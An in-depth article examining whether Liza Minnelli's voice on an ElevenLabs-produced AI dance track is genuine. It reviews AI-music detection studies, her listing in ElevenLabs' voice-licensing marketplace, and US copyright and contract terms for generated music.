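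The better method uses the separation software only to measure how loud the voice is over time and in each frequency band. A small network combines those measurements with the detector's score for the whole mix in two-second pieces, and the method averages the results over the track. If the voice is much louder than the music and the mix still doesn't look generated, the voice is probably real. This cut the false alarms to 26.2%, though the true figure may be higher because the separation software was trained on the same 150 songs. The method is also of little use when a loud generated backing dominates, because the mix then looks generated whether the voice is real or cloned. That could easily be the case with a few shouts over deep house. The most useful passage would be one where the music drops out behind her, if the track has one.

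Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026) refined the idea in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* by mapping the probability of generated sound across time and 32 frequency bands. The new model did well on vocals, drums and guitar, including on songs from a second collection, but failed on bass. During pauses in the singing, its score for the voice stayed around 0.5, which is inconclusive, and Minnelli's voice is absent from most of her track. The model also computes each point on its map from five seconds of audio, so a two-second shout would fill less than half of the sample.

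Measuring the overall share of AI in a track doesn't help much either. In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much of a song's sound energy comes from generated stems. They built 21,212 mixes from 240 songs, and the model's estimates were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points on songs held back for testing. If Minnelli's voice made up 10% of the energy in her track, an invented but plausible figure, the correct AI share would be 90% with a recorded voice and 100% with a clone. But the model's estimates for fully generated mixes topped out at roughly 85% to 95%, so a reading of 90% would fit either case.

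The same team found that an ordinary detector picked up generated drums and guitar far more reliably than generated vocals, which carried only a faint trace of generation. Namballa and colleagues got better results on vocals, probably because their model also receives information about when and where the voice is prominent.

None of the three studies used a real voice clone. Their "generated" vocals were human performances run through a compressor, without the equalising and mastering that a commercial release would normally get. Nobody knows how well the results apply to ElevenLabs' clones, or to someone shouting instead of singing. The detectors also learned to flag a real singer's performance because of how a computer had processed it. If Minnelli's engineer cleaned up her recording with a neural tool that leaves similar traces, a detector of this kind might flag it too.

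Identifying the speaker is a separate task. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (Salvi, Koops and Quinton, 2025) describes a system built at Universal Music Group that filters out crude fakes, then matches the remaining voices to known singers. The equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 4.3% on authentic commercial recordings. On a set of 247 real and fake tracks from social media, by six artists, it was 19.2% without the filter and 15.6% with it. The system is meant to protect singers from good imitations, so it should match a convincing clone of Minnelli to Minnelli. A match would therefore rule out an unaltered impressionist but wouldn't show whether the voice was cloned.

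File quality also matters. Salvi and colleagues converted everything to 16,000 samples per second, a common rate in speech research, which keeps only frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (2026) argues that this discards useful evidence, including breath textures and high overtones, and recommends using the full 44,100 samples per second. Anyone testing Minnelli's track should start from a lossless copy, because an MP3 may have lost some of the same detail.

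### How much a positive result would prove

Even a much better detector could mislead, because most voices on records are presumably real. If 100 of 1,000 tracks like this one had cloned voices, a detector that caught 95% of clones and wrongly flagged 5% of real voices would flag 95 clones and 45 real voices. About 32% of the flagged voices would therefore be real.

The 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic compared with current research on mixed tracks. The table keeps the invented 95% catch rate but replaces the 5% with the two false-alarm rates that Rigaud and colleagues measured for a real voice over a generated backing.

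| False-alarm rate | Clones flagged (of 100) | Real voices flagged (of 900) | Chance that a flagged voice is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% (invented) | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 26.2% (their improved method) | 95 | 236 | 71% |
| 94.7% (separate, then detect) | 95 | 852 | 90% |

In the last row, nine in ten of the flagged voices are real, the same proportion as before the test, so a flag is no evidence that a voice was cloned.

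A negative result from the hypothetical detector would be more reliable than a positive one. The detector would pass 855 real voices and miss 5 clones, so only about one in 170 unflagged voices would be a clone.

The result also depends on the assumption that one in ten such voices is cloned, a rate nobody has measured for records like this. Minnelli's explicit denial is a reason to assume a lower rate. If only one in fifty were cloned, the same detector would flag 19 clones and 49 real voices per 1,000 tracks, so 72% of the flagged voices would be real.

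## Minnelli's voice in ElevenLabs' licensing catalogue

When Minnelli denied that the voice on her track was a clone, she also wrote that she would not let ElevenLabs "Create, clone or copy my voice!" But ten weeks earlier, the company had announced that her voice was available for licensing, and in July 2024 she had publicly welcomed its clone of her mother's voice. The most likely explanation is that she was thinking only of the new track and worded her refusal too broadly, but the evidence for this is thin.

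### Judy Garland's voice in the reading app

ElevenLabs makes an app that reads articles, PDFs and e-books aloud. In July 2024 it announced that it would add the cloned voices of four dead film stars to the app with their estates' permission: Garland, Laurence Olivier, James Dean and Burt Reynolds. Minnelli spoke for the Garland estate. In the statement that Playbill published, she said it was "exciting to see our mother's voice available" and that she expected the technology to bring "new fans to Mama".

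The permission let users have Garland's voice read to them in the app, but not use it to make their own recordings. The estates had also arranged for the software to block swear words and other unsuitable text. These limits were a matter of choice, since cloning the voice was easy. NBC New York reported that thirty minutes of a film star's speech was enough for a "professional voice clone".

By November 2025 Garland's voice was also in the Iconic Marketplace, where businesses can ask to use it in advertisements. The estate had apparently gone from allowing private listening to considering commercial use in sixteen months. Minnelli's part in that decision is not public. James Dean's voice was in the app deal but not among the marketplace's first voices, so voices in one ElevenLabs product were not automatically added to the other.

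Minnelli's enthusiasm for the Garland voice clone is weak evidence of what she wanted for herself, because she can still record new material and her mother can't.

### The November 2025 listing

ElevenLabs opened the marketplace on 11 November 2025. *Announcing Partnership with Sir Michael Caine to Newly Launched Iconic Marketplace* was mostly about Caine, but it also listed more than 25 other voices as "available on the platform today" and named four of them: Maya Angelou, Alan Turing, Art Garfunkel and "Liza Minelli". A copy from launch day already includes her name, with the same misspelling.

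The A.V. Club printed all 28 names and noted that only four belonged to living people: Caine, Minnelli, Garfunkel and Al Joyner, an Olympic triple jump champion. Its headline described Caine and Minnelli as giving the company a "greenlight to clone their voices".

CTech's *From resistance to adoption* reported that ElevenLabs had "introduced voice models" from Matthew McConaughey, Minnelli and Angelou. But McConaughey is not among the 28, and his clone reads a Spanish version of his newsletter under a separate arrangement. CTech seems to have conflated several deals, so its report is poor evidence that a model of Minnelli's voice existed.

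Neither these reports nor the announcement quotes Minnelli on the listing, although the announcement includes statements from Caine, from ElevenLabs' chief executive and from CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the rights of famous figures. The evidence that she agreed to join the catalogue therefore comes from ElevenLabs.

### How a customer licenses a voice

The process has four steps, according to ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, the catalogue's web page:

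1. A business, studio, agency or independent creator picks a voice and describes the project, including its purpose and audience.
2. The person, or whoever holds the rights, reviews the request and can turn it down.
3. If the answer is yes, the two sides sign a licence that sets the permitted uses, the territories and the period.
4. ElevenLabs' software generates the speech.

The company warns that this can take several weeks or longer. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* describes ElevenLabs as the intermediary, with rights holders approving every commercial use in advance.

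Appearing in the catalogue thus requires one permission, and each project requires another. A listing is evidence only of the first, because Minnelli could have stayed in the catalogue while rejecting every request.

A listing doesn't prove that a clone exists, either. According to The A.V. Club, ElevenLabs replicates a voice after the parties have agreed a licence, either by cloning it or by synthesising it from archive material. If the company followed that order with Minnelli, it didn't need to build anything until a customer had agreed a licence. However, it clearly had some clones ready in advance. Garland's was already in the reading app, and a synthetic Caine speaks in a demonstration on the company's website. The phrase "available on the platform today" also suggests finished voices, but it could just mean that customers could start sending requests.

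Neither the launch announcement nor the catalogue page names a customer for Minnelli's voice. Even if ElevenLabs had a clone of her voice ready, that wouldn't show that anyone used it on "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This". The representative eWeek cited said the voice on the track is her own.

### What Celia Cruz's estate allowed

The estate of Celia Cruz, the Cuban singer known as the Queen of Salsa, who died in 2003, has explained its terms in far more detail than Minnelli has. The journalist Henry Cruz (2026) recounts in *Celia Cruz* that in July 2023 the estate publicly opposed any use of her voice or image with AI without its express permission. Yotuel Luengo still recreated her voice that year without authorisation for a new version of the song "Patria y Vida", and the duo Gente de Zona used it at an awards show in February 2024, also without authorisation.

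In June 2026 Celia Cruz's executor, Omer Pardillo, announced that ElevenLabs had cloned her voice. According to 14ymedio's *Celia Cruz, la "primera artista latina" con una voz recreada* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, Pardillo said that the voice already exists and is registered, but that he will review every proposal. He asks himself whether Cruz would have liked it. He has ruled out political campaigns and is considering audiobooks, educational material and answers based on things Cruz said. He had doubts about the technology at first, but ElevenLabs' earlier work on the voice of Maya Angelou, whom he had met through Cruz, resolved them.

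In July the estate also ruled out new music, saying, "We're not creating new songs or trying to reinvent Celia" (Gardinet, 2026, *Celia Cruz's voice is entering the AI era*). The clone is meant to let her tell her own story.

Her entry in the ElevenLabs catalogue mentions none of these limits. It calls her voice "electrifying" and lists it as available in English and Spanish, although Pardillo told EFE that Spanish has priority and that he would consider only small projects in English. A customer would have to learn from the estate or the press that songs are banned. Minnelli's listing could also have left out important conditions, perhaps including one against using a clone in music.

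Cruz's estate accepts a cloned voice but no new songs, while Minnelli released a new song with generated music and says she refused a cloned voice. Unlike Minnelli, the estate can't make a fresh recording. But under the estate's rule, and by Minnelli's account of her track, no clone performs on a new song.

### When Minnelli's name disappeared

The catalogue page from 24 November 2026 has 39 entries: 26 real people and 13 characters owned by the toy company Hasbro, such as Mr. Potato Head. Garfunkel, Feinstein and Garland are there, but Minnelli isn't.

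Translated copies of the page help to date the change. The earliest copy without Minnelli is the Swedish version, ElevenLabs' *Licensiera legendariska röster*, from 24 October 2026. The French version, *Text to Speech avec des voix célèbres, sous licence officielle*, has the same 39 names on 17 November, as does the German version, *Text to Speech mit bekannten Stimmen, offiziell lizenziert*, on 5 December. Her name was therefore missing for at least six weeks, so a temporary fault on the page is unlikely. But it could have disappeared at any time in the eleven months between the launch announcement and the Swedish copy, including before she wrote her post in January.

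Minnelli may still have been listed when the album came out, but the evidence is weak. In its press release of 21 January, ElevenLabs wrote that several of the album's artists "will also join" the marketplace, but in its blog announcement it wrote that several "are on" it. It didn't name them in either text. Only two of the album's 13 original artists, Garfunkel and Feinstein, appear in the autumn catalogue. Two is low for "several", so the blog's writer may have been counting Minnelli as well. But the writer could also have been counting artists who were about to join, or using the word loosely.

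Neither ElevenLabs nor Minnelli seems to have explained her absence from the catalogue. Journalists could have asked about the listing in January, when the refusal was news. The Star mentioned the company's licensing of cloned voices alongside her post, but not that she had been in the catalogue. The Daily Beast quoted the refusal and named Caine and McConaughey, but not Minnelli, as actors who had voice partnerships with ElevenLabs.

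Her absence looks less significant given how many other voices are also missing. Thirteen of the 28 launch voices had gone by October 2026, including Burt Reynolds, Mark Twain, Amelia Earhart, Alan Turing and all eight athletes, from Babe Ruth to Joyner. This pattern suggests that some voices were removed together. An agency might have ended its agreement for several clients at once, or ElevenLabs might have dropped voices that few customers wanted. Either could also explain Minnelli's absence.

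### Reconciling the listing with the refusal

If Minnelli had withdrawn from the marketplace before 21 January, there would be no contradiction. She would have agreed to license her voice in November, changed her mind, and written truthfully in January that she would not allow a clone. Her later absence from the marketplace fits this explanation, but it is weaker evidence because other people disappeared from it too.

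Minnelli's absence makes it more likely that she withdrew, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Of the other 27 launch voices, 12 (44%) disappeared. Suppose that Minnelli's voice had the same 44% chance of disappearing if she didn't decide to leave, and was certain to disappear if she did. Its absence then multiplies the odds that she withdrew by about 2.25 (1/0.44). An initial probability of 20%, an invented figure, would rise to 36%. The athletes may have left as a group for reasons unrelated to her. Without them, only 4 of the other 19 voices disappeared, and the same 20% would rise to 54%.

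Even the higher figure includes a withdrawal at any time before late October. Minnelli might have left in the spring, after her own post made the listing awkward, and a withdrawal then wouldn't explain what she wrote in January.

Alternatively, the listing may have offered more than she had agreed to. The January press release says companies can use the marketplace to request an artist's "voice, style, or musical identity", so joining it need not mean accepting a voice clone. Minnelli may have agreed only to consider offers, and ElevenLabs may then have advertised her voice as available. The misspelling of her name suggests that her team may not have checked the announcement, though people often miss typing errors when they check.

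It is much less likely that ElevenLabs listed her with no agreement at all. The company was promoting the marketplace as consent-based, and CTech reports that two voice actors had already sued it for allegedly cloning their voices without permission. Advertising a living star's voice without asking her would have been reckless. Minnelli also went on to release a record with ElevenLabs, and she called the company "great" in the same sentence as her refusal. People don't usually praise a business that has just misused their name.

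The refusal could also have applied only to the new track, though the wording doesn't fit that reading well. The track is what her critics were arguing about, and her next sentence begins "On this dance track". If she meant only the track, her statement could be true even if The A.V. Club was right that she had allowed cloning and the permission was still in force. But in the text that Yardbarker carried, the refusal comes before any mention of AI vocals on the track, and "will not allow" refers to the future, when "did not allow" would have been more natural for a finished song. Yardbarker paraphrased her as saying she would "never" let an AI company recreate her voice, which is a reasonable interpretation, although "never" isn't in the post.

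Minnelli may have written loosely. The rest of the post is exuberant, and DNA Magazine quotes her telling followers to "shake your pretty buns to the music". Someone in that mood, and annoyed with trolls, could easily turn "there is no clone on this record" into a general rule. She might also have meant that ElevenLabs could not clone her on its own initiative. She could then have stayed in the catalogue, where she had the right to approve or reject every project.

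The evidence slightly favours the explanation that Minnelli's statement was about this track and was loosely worded. This requires no undisclosed withdrawal or contract dispute, and it fits both the accusation she was answering and her friendly tone towards the company. The main alternative is that she had withdrawn from the catalogue before she wrote the post. A copy of the catalogue from mid-January 2026 would help to decide between them. If her name was still there, she probably hadn't withdrawn by then.

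## Minnelli's case for AI as a means of expression, and the claim of ownership

Minnelli's Facebook post answered people who thought her voice was fake, but she gave her reasons for working with AI in a statement in ElevenLabs' press release for the album. She was interested in new tools "in service of expression, not instead of it", and said the project respects the artist's voice, choices and ownership. She said her parents had created "wonderful dreams that were owned by other people", whereas ElevenLabs lets anyone be "a creator and owner".

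Minnelli's claim about expression is fair for her own performance, if she recorded it as she says, but the model did work that other musicians would normally have done. Her claim about ownership is weaker. According to ElevenLabs, she keeps the track and all its streaming revenue, but under US law she probably can't stop other people from copying much of the music.

### The work the model did

On a dance record, somebody has to program the drums, write the bass line, choose the chords and decide when each part comes in. Pet Shop Boys and Julian Mendelsohn oversaw that work on Minnelli's 1989 album *Results*. Eleven Music did at least some of it for the 2026 track. Probably few jobs were at stake, because many house producers make a whole track alone on a computer. Minnelli's team also hired musicians and arrangers as consultants, though it is unclear whether any of them played or wrote any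 of the music.

Whether anyone lost work also depends on what Minnelli would have done without the software. If she would have hired a producer, that producer lost a job. If nobody would have paid for a dance single to promote a memoir, the record would not have been made, and the consultants gained a little work.

Musicians worry more about the market as a whole. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *A.I., Art, and Copyright* (2025), a conversation between three of its staff, the lawyer Jalyce Mangum says people in the music community told the Office they feared that voice clones would reduce their income, that AI in sound recordings would displace human labour, and that quickly generated material would swamp human work. Minnelli's track could contribute to these problems even if it put nobody out of work, since ElevenLabs made the album to show other people what its generator can do.

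Mangum also draws a distinction very close to Minnelli's. In her view, AI is a tool when it improves on what a person is expressing, and a substitute when it becomes "the source of the expressive choices". Her example is the country singer Randy Travis, whose health problems have left him with limited speech. For his song "Where That Came From", another singer recorded the vocal, and a production team used AI to make it sound like Travis. The Office registered the recording and regards it as an assistive use.

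Travis's record fits the Office's idea of a tool better than Minnelli's does, even though his has an AI voice and hers, she says, does not. A human singer chose the phrasing and timing on his vocal, and the software changed the tone. On Minnelli's track, the software may have chosen every note of the music. Her "not instead of it" is true of the whole record only if someone did a good deal to shape the backing, and nobody has said how much anyone did.

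Her claim that the project respects the artist's choices is also hard to check. Mashable noted that she had largely stepped back from public life while dealing with health issues. She may have picked the genre, rejected several versions of the backing and approved the mix, or she may have recorded her lines and left the rest to her team.

### Bateman's objections and the replies

Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and author who opposes generative AI in the arts, told Mashable that the first thing to ask about a celebrity in an AI project is how much the company paid. She said that nobody legitimate in the business works with technology companies for free, and that the companies are buying acceptance from an audience that doesn't make films or music. She was talking about such partnerships in general and gave no evidence about Minnelli's.

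No payment from ElevenLabs to Minnelli is publicly known. The press release mentions streaming revenue but no fee, and Mashable gives no figure. Minnelli said everyone was being paid, but not who was paying or whether "everyone" included her.

A fee wouldn't make her statement false, but it would be a reason to give her endorsement less weight. She stood to gain in any case, because the album brought her publicity seven weeks before her memoir came out. ElevenLabs gained too. The line about anyone becoming a creator and owner would work as an advertisement for its software, and Weatherbed, in *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator*, treats the record as marketing for both Eleven Music and the voice marketplace, and as an attempt to win artists over directly while the major labels were making deals with other AI companies.

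Bateman's other complaint is about training data. An AI system, she said, is nearly always made "wholly out of completely stolen work". That doesn't apply to Eleven Music if, as ElevenLabs says, the company trained it only on licensed music. But she also compared using AI to mashing together three meals by great chefs and moulding the result into the shape of a chicken breast. "Did you cook that?" she asked. Licensing the music doesn't answer this second objection, which is about whether the person using the AI made the work.

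In the press release, Art Garfunkel replied to this sort of criticism by placing AI in a line of inventions "from microphones to multitrack recording". Both changed who got work and how people performed. The microphone let crooners sing softly over a big band, and multitrack tape let one musician play every part, but neither supplied any notes. Garfunkel's comparison is a good answer to people who distrust any new machine in a studio, and it suits his own track, on which he reads prose that he wrote. But it is less help in deciding who is the author of a generated bass line.

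Michael Feinstein pointed out that George Gershwin was always interested in technology. Gershwin recorded many piano rolls, the perforated paper strips that operate a player piano, and a roll could hold more notes than two hands can play at once. But a person still had to decide which notes to punch. Feinstein's better argument is that the software offers options and creators make the final choices. Choosing well is a skill that record producers have always needed. But picking the best of several generated results counts for very little under US copyright law.

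### Why her parents owned so little

Judy Garland and the director Vincente Minnelli did much of their best-known work for the studio MGM, including *Meet Me in St. Louis*, the 1944 musical that he directed and she starred in. US law treats an employer as the author of a film that its employees make as part of their job. MGM therefore owned the films, and Liza Minnelli is right that her parents' dreams belonged to other people.

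They lost out because of their contracts, though, and AI doesn't change those. A singer who pays for her own session can own the recording with or without AI, unless she signs away the rights. Minnelli's argument is strongest as a point about cost. Performers often gave up ownership because somebody else was paying for the orchestra and the studio. If software makes the accompaniment almost free, a performer may not need a backer who wants the rights in return.

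That only helps if the performer can own the result. MGM could at least own its films, because people wrote, acted in, scored and photographed them.

### The words and the voice

The Copyright Office's staff note that one song can involve two separate copyrights, one in the composition and one in the sound recording. The composition is the melody, harmony and words, which anyone could perform. The recording is one performance of it. The owner of either copyright can stop others from certain uses of the work, such as copying and distributing it.

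Minnelli's words probably have no copyright, whoever wrote them. Titles, names and short phrases don't qualify, as Robert Kasunic, the U.S. Copyright Office's director of registration policy, confirmed in the Office's webinar transcript *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). "All eyes on you" is a short phrase, and "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" is both a short phrase and a title, so neither would qualify even if the track used no AI. Any longer passage among the track's "various phrases" might qualify.

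The recording of her voice is more likely to qualify for copyright, because a performance can have a copyright even when the words don't. Minnelli's delivery is presumably why anyone wanted her on the track. A single shout may be too short to contain enough creativity, but several shouts, chosen from different takes and treated by an engineer, probably contain enough. The copyright would belong to Minnelli, the producer or both, depending on who contributed what and what they signed.

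In one of the webinar's invented examples, a label finds an unknown tape of Elvis Presley singing Kander and Ebb's "New York, New York", which Minnelli introduced in the 1977 film of that name. The label uses AI to isolate his voice, remove noise and turn mono into stereo, and then its musicians record a new accompaniment. The Office's Erik Bertin said that the label could register the sound recording without mentioning AI, because the AI changes are too minor to count. Using Auto-Tune doesn't weaken a copyright claim either, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm that summarised the Office's later report. Minnelli's engineer could therefore clean up and tune her voice without weakening her rights in it. But the Elvis example doesn't settle the status of her accompaniment, which a model generated instead of musicians.

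In the United States, copyright in a recording also covers only the actual sounds, so it would not stop an impressionist from shouting the same lines in the same manner. Performers have to rely on other laws to prevent imitation, and that protection varies from state to state. In 1988, for example, a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a soundalike in a car advertisement. The Copyright Office has called for a federal right covering everyone's voice and likeness.

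### The generated music

The main US guidance that applies to the music is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Office concluded that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, or material where a person has too little control over the expressive elements. It found that prompts alone didn't give enough control with the technology then generally available. Human work that remains perceptible in the output is still protected, and the Office judges each case on its facts.

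The reasoning about prompts depends on the difference between an idea, which nobody can own, and the way someone expresses it. The law firm Finnegan quotes the Office's view that prompts are instructions that "convey unprotectible ideas" and do not control how the system turns them into a finished work. A request for deep house at 124 beats a minute with warm piano chords could produce thousands of different tracks, and the person who typed it would have supplied the idea for them without choosing the notes.

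A composition plan is a harder case, because it gives the user much more control than a one-line prompt. A user who writes original lyrics into the plan would own those lyrics. But the model still determines the notes, so the Office would probably treat the musical part of most plans as a very long prompt.

Editing can make a difference. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), its announcement of the report, the Office said that creative arrangements or modifications of AI output can qualify. In this legal sense, an arrangement is the way a person selects and orders the material. What Minnelli's team did to the backing therefore determines most of what anyone could own in it. Applying the Office's principles gives roughly these results:

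| What a person did to the music | What US copyright would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Typed a prompt and kept the best result | Nothing |
| Wrote a detailed plan with styles and lengths but no notes | Probably nothing |
| Cut up the stems and put the pieces in a new order | The new order, if it is creative enough, but not the generated sounds |
| Gave the model an original melody to build on | The melody, if it is still recognisable |
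| Replaced the generated bass with a newly written and played part | The new part |

The consultants could have done any of these. Minnelli's side would have a much stronger claim of ownership if a musician had rewritten the chords than if the musician had only listened to several versions and recommended one.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) describes a similar case, a graphic novel that combined text by a human author with images from the generator Midjourney. In February 2023 the Office decided that copyright could protect the book as a whole but not the individual images. On Minnelli's track, her voice corresponds to the text and the generated backing to the images. But the book's author also selected and arranged many pictures and captions. Placing a few shouts over one backing involves fewer choices, so copyright in the combination would be thin.

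If nobody reworked the music, a stranger who uploaded the complete song would probably be infringing, because the upload would copy Minnelli's recorded voice, but a stranger who looped 20 seconds from a passage without her voice under a new vocal probably would not be.

In the US, the public performance right in a sound recording applies only to digital audio transmissions, so an ordinary AM or FM station owes royalties for the composition but not for the recording. Minnelli's words are too short for copyright, and the rest of the composition may be entirely generated. In that case, an FM station could in principle play the song without owing any royalties.

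Courts and copyright offices in other countries may decide differently. Chris Weston of the Copyright Office mentions a Chinese court that recognised copyright in an AI picture because its author had been creative enough in prompting the tool and revising the output. South Korea registered an AI-generated film as a compilation, based on how people had selected and arranged its parts. Neither decision involves music, but the same backing could be protected in China even if it isn't in the United States.

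### Registering the track, and the court cases

Copyright exists as soon as someone fixes a work in a recording or on paper. In the United States, registration brings further benefits, and the owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing. Neither the press release nor ElevenLabs' announcement mentions a registration for Minnelli's song.

An applicant would have to disclose the generated backing. The Office's test is whether the AI material would qualify for copyright if a human had made it, and several minutes of house music would. The form has a space for excluded material, where "music generated by AI" should be enough, and another for the applicant's claim, such as the spoken performance. Kasunic also suggested a simpler approach for works like this, registering the human part before combining it with anything generated. Minnelli could register her vocal stem alone.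 Leaving the AI out of the form wouldn't necessarily make the registration invalid, but she still couldn't sue someone for copying the generated part.

The courts have so far changed little. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture made by his AI system, with the system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This leaves the requirement of a human author in place but doesn't endorse it, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the question in a later case. Thaler's case is also a poor comparison for Minnelli's track, since people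 obviously contributed to the track.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is much closer. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it, and he sued in September 2024. The Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed five days before Minnelli's song came out, describes how Allen generated an array of images and selected his favourite. It argues that this "machine-made image is not copyrightable" and that his later changes in Photoshop were modest. Allen's method looks very much like Feinstein's, except that Feinstein's options and final choices were backing tracks rather than images.

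Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard to his extensive work with Midjourney. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still open when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) discussed it on 7 July, and there seems to have been no decision by early December. A win for Allen would strengthen the claim of whoever wrote the prompts for Minnelli's backing track, but it would come from one trial court, and the government could appeal.

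### Owning a file under ElevenLabs' terms

Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs told NBC News that users who create music with the company's software "own that entirely". Under ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), updated on 9 October, customers keep all rights in their inputs and outputs, but only "as between you and ElevenLabs". The company is promising not to claim the music for itself, not that a copyright exists. A contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise, so ElevenLabs also can't guarantee the "full authorship" that it advertised to the album's artists.

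L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which Garland's voice clone reads in ElevenLabs' trailer, is out of copyright. A publisher can print the novel, own the copies and keep all the money from selling them, but can't stop a rival from printing it too. Minnelli's position on her backing music is much the same if it is wholly generated. She can own and sell the file but can't stop others from copying that music.

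Two customers could get similar music. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes an ElevenLabs clause warning that output "may not be unique across users". An exact match is unlikely because the same prompt can give a different track each time. But if two tracks did match and neither customer had added anything, neither could use copyright to stop the other from using the music.

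ElevenLabs also restricted how customers could use the music they generated. Its *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) were in force when the song came out and applied to anyone who had signed up since 21 November 2025. Free users could generate 11 minutes of music a month but couldn't download it. Starter, the next plan, added downloads, and the Creator plan added streaming releases. The Creator plan prohibited use in advertising, film, television and "public playback", which on an ordinary reading includes playing a dance track in a nightclub.

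The bigger Scale and Business plans allowed public playback, but none of the standard plans allowed physical media, which would rule out a vinyl single. All of them required a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs", at least as prominent as the text around it. The word "anyone" in Minnelli's statement therefore overstated the access available in January. Anyone could generate a song, but customers had to pay for the right to release it, and the company still restricted where they could do so.

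Minnelli's team probably had its own agreement. Her track was sold in download stores and available on streaming services. The standard terms for Creator and above dealt with streaming but prohibited "offline commercial use" without defining it. ElevenLabs had barred earlier Enterprise customers from streaming platforms, but from late November new Enterprise customers could negotiate their terms, so a special licence for the album would have been easy to arrange.

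The rules have since become looser. Under the October 2026 terms, customers on paid plans no longer have to credit ElevenLabs, and they can use the music commercially online and offline, except in film, television, radio and larger video games, which only the top Enterprise plan covers. The standard music terms also let free users use the music commercially, even though they still can't download anything. However, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)*, its general terms for customers in the European Economic Area, limit free users to non-commercial purposes.

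These limits come from a contract, so they bind only the customer. If a piece of music has no copyright, a stranger could copy it from Spotify and use it in a film, but the customer who paid to generate it would be breaking the contract by doing the same.

The customer also carries some of the risk. In January, ElevenLabs promoted Eleven Music as a source of "rights-cleared" compositions. Its current terms make customers responsible for reviewing the output for clearance before publishing it and require them to guarantee that their use won't violate anyone else's rights. Customers therefore can't rely on the advertisement alone if a generated melody matches an existing song.

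Minnelli said the project respects the artist's voice, but ElevenLabs' standard terms would be hard to reconcile with her refusal to be cloned. According to Terms.law, a website that explains legal terms, they give the company a licence to use customers' voices and content to train models and make derivative works, though it promises not to sell a customer's voice on its own without permission. Either Minnelli had different terms, her team mixed the vocal without putting it through ElevenLabs' software, or nobody considered the conflict.

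### All of the streaming revenue

ElevenLabs' promise about money is clearer than its promise about ownership. The artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels, which the company said sends all streaming revenue back to them (Weatherbed reports 100 percent). These payments don't depend on copyright in the music, because a streaming service normally pays whoever supplied the recording, through a distributor or label. The distributor or label may keep a share first, so "all" presumably means all of what reaches the artist.

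This is an advantage over many recording deals, in which a label keeps most of the income and a producer may take a few per cent. But the income may be small. At an assumed $0.004 per stream, 100,000 streams would earn $400 before deductions. ElevenLabs gave up little by letting the artists keep sums of that size, and in return it could put Minnelli's name at the top of the list.

The promise also covers only streaming. The press release doesn't specify what happens to money from downloads, or whether Minnelli could license the song for a film without asking ElevenLabs. Its general promise of "full ownership" and "commercial rights" suggests that she could, but the standard terms contain restrictions, and neither side has published the contract that would show whether they applied to her.

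## How news reports came to disagree about the voice

News outlets and blogs variously described the voice on Minnelli's track as authentic, synthetic or too unclear to classify, though most relied on the same few documents. Only a couple of small publishers reported that the voice was artificial. The larger outlets caused confusion with a careless headline or a general remark about the album that readers could easily apply to her.

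### Thirteen descriptions of one voice

The plainest claims that the voice was synthetic come from Unboxed AI (2026), an anonymous blog that refers to "voices modelled after Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel", and from Effingham Radio, which describes "synthetic vocals styled after well-known performers". By contrast, EDGE Media Network's *Liza Minnelli Defends AI Collaboration on First New Song in 13 Years* treats Minnelli's denial as settling the question. Far Out's *Liza Minnelli’s first music in 13 years is an AI dance track* contradicts itself, describing the track as "made entirely by AI" in one paragraph and mentioning Minnelli's "own spoken declarations" in the next. DoYouRemember, a nostalgia site, cites The Guardian for the view that AI supplied the musical arrangements but not her vocals.

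| Outlet | Date (2026) | Description of the voice | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BroadwayWorld | 21 January | "authentic vocals" | No source given |
| Mashable | 21 January | "An AI Liza Minnelli" in the headline; the article doesn't discuss cloning on the track | Press release, company spokesperson, the reviewer's own listening |
| Consequence | About 21 January | Unclear whether human or generated | Press release and Billboard |
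| Unboxed AI | January | "modelled after" Minnelli's | Probably the company's publicity |
| Effingham Radio | After the release | "synthetic vocals" | An unspecified company statement |
| eWeek | 22 January | Her actual voice | Her representative, through another outlet |
| Coleman, Entertainment Weekly | 22 January | Apparently not AI | Her Facebook post |
| DNA Magazine | By 25 January | "100 per cent hers" | Her Facebook post |
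| The Guardian, as cited by DoYouRemember | After the release | Not AI | Minnelli |
| Far Out | After the post | Her own, on a track "made entirely by AI" | Her Facebook post and the press release |
| The Daily Beast | After the post | Not AI, she "claims" | Her Facebook post |
| EDGE Media Network | After the post | Not a clone | Her social media post |
| The Star, reprinting the New York Daily News | 2 February | Not AI | Her Facebook post |

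Most of the outlets in the table accept or repeat the claim that the voice is Minnelli's. Only eWeek cites a source other than Minnelli, and that source was her representative.

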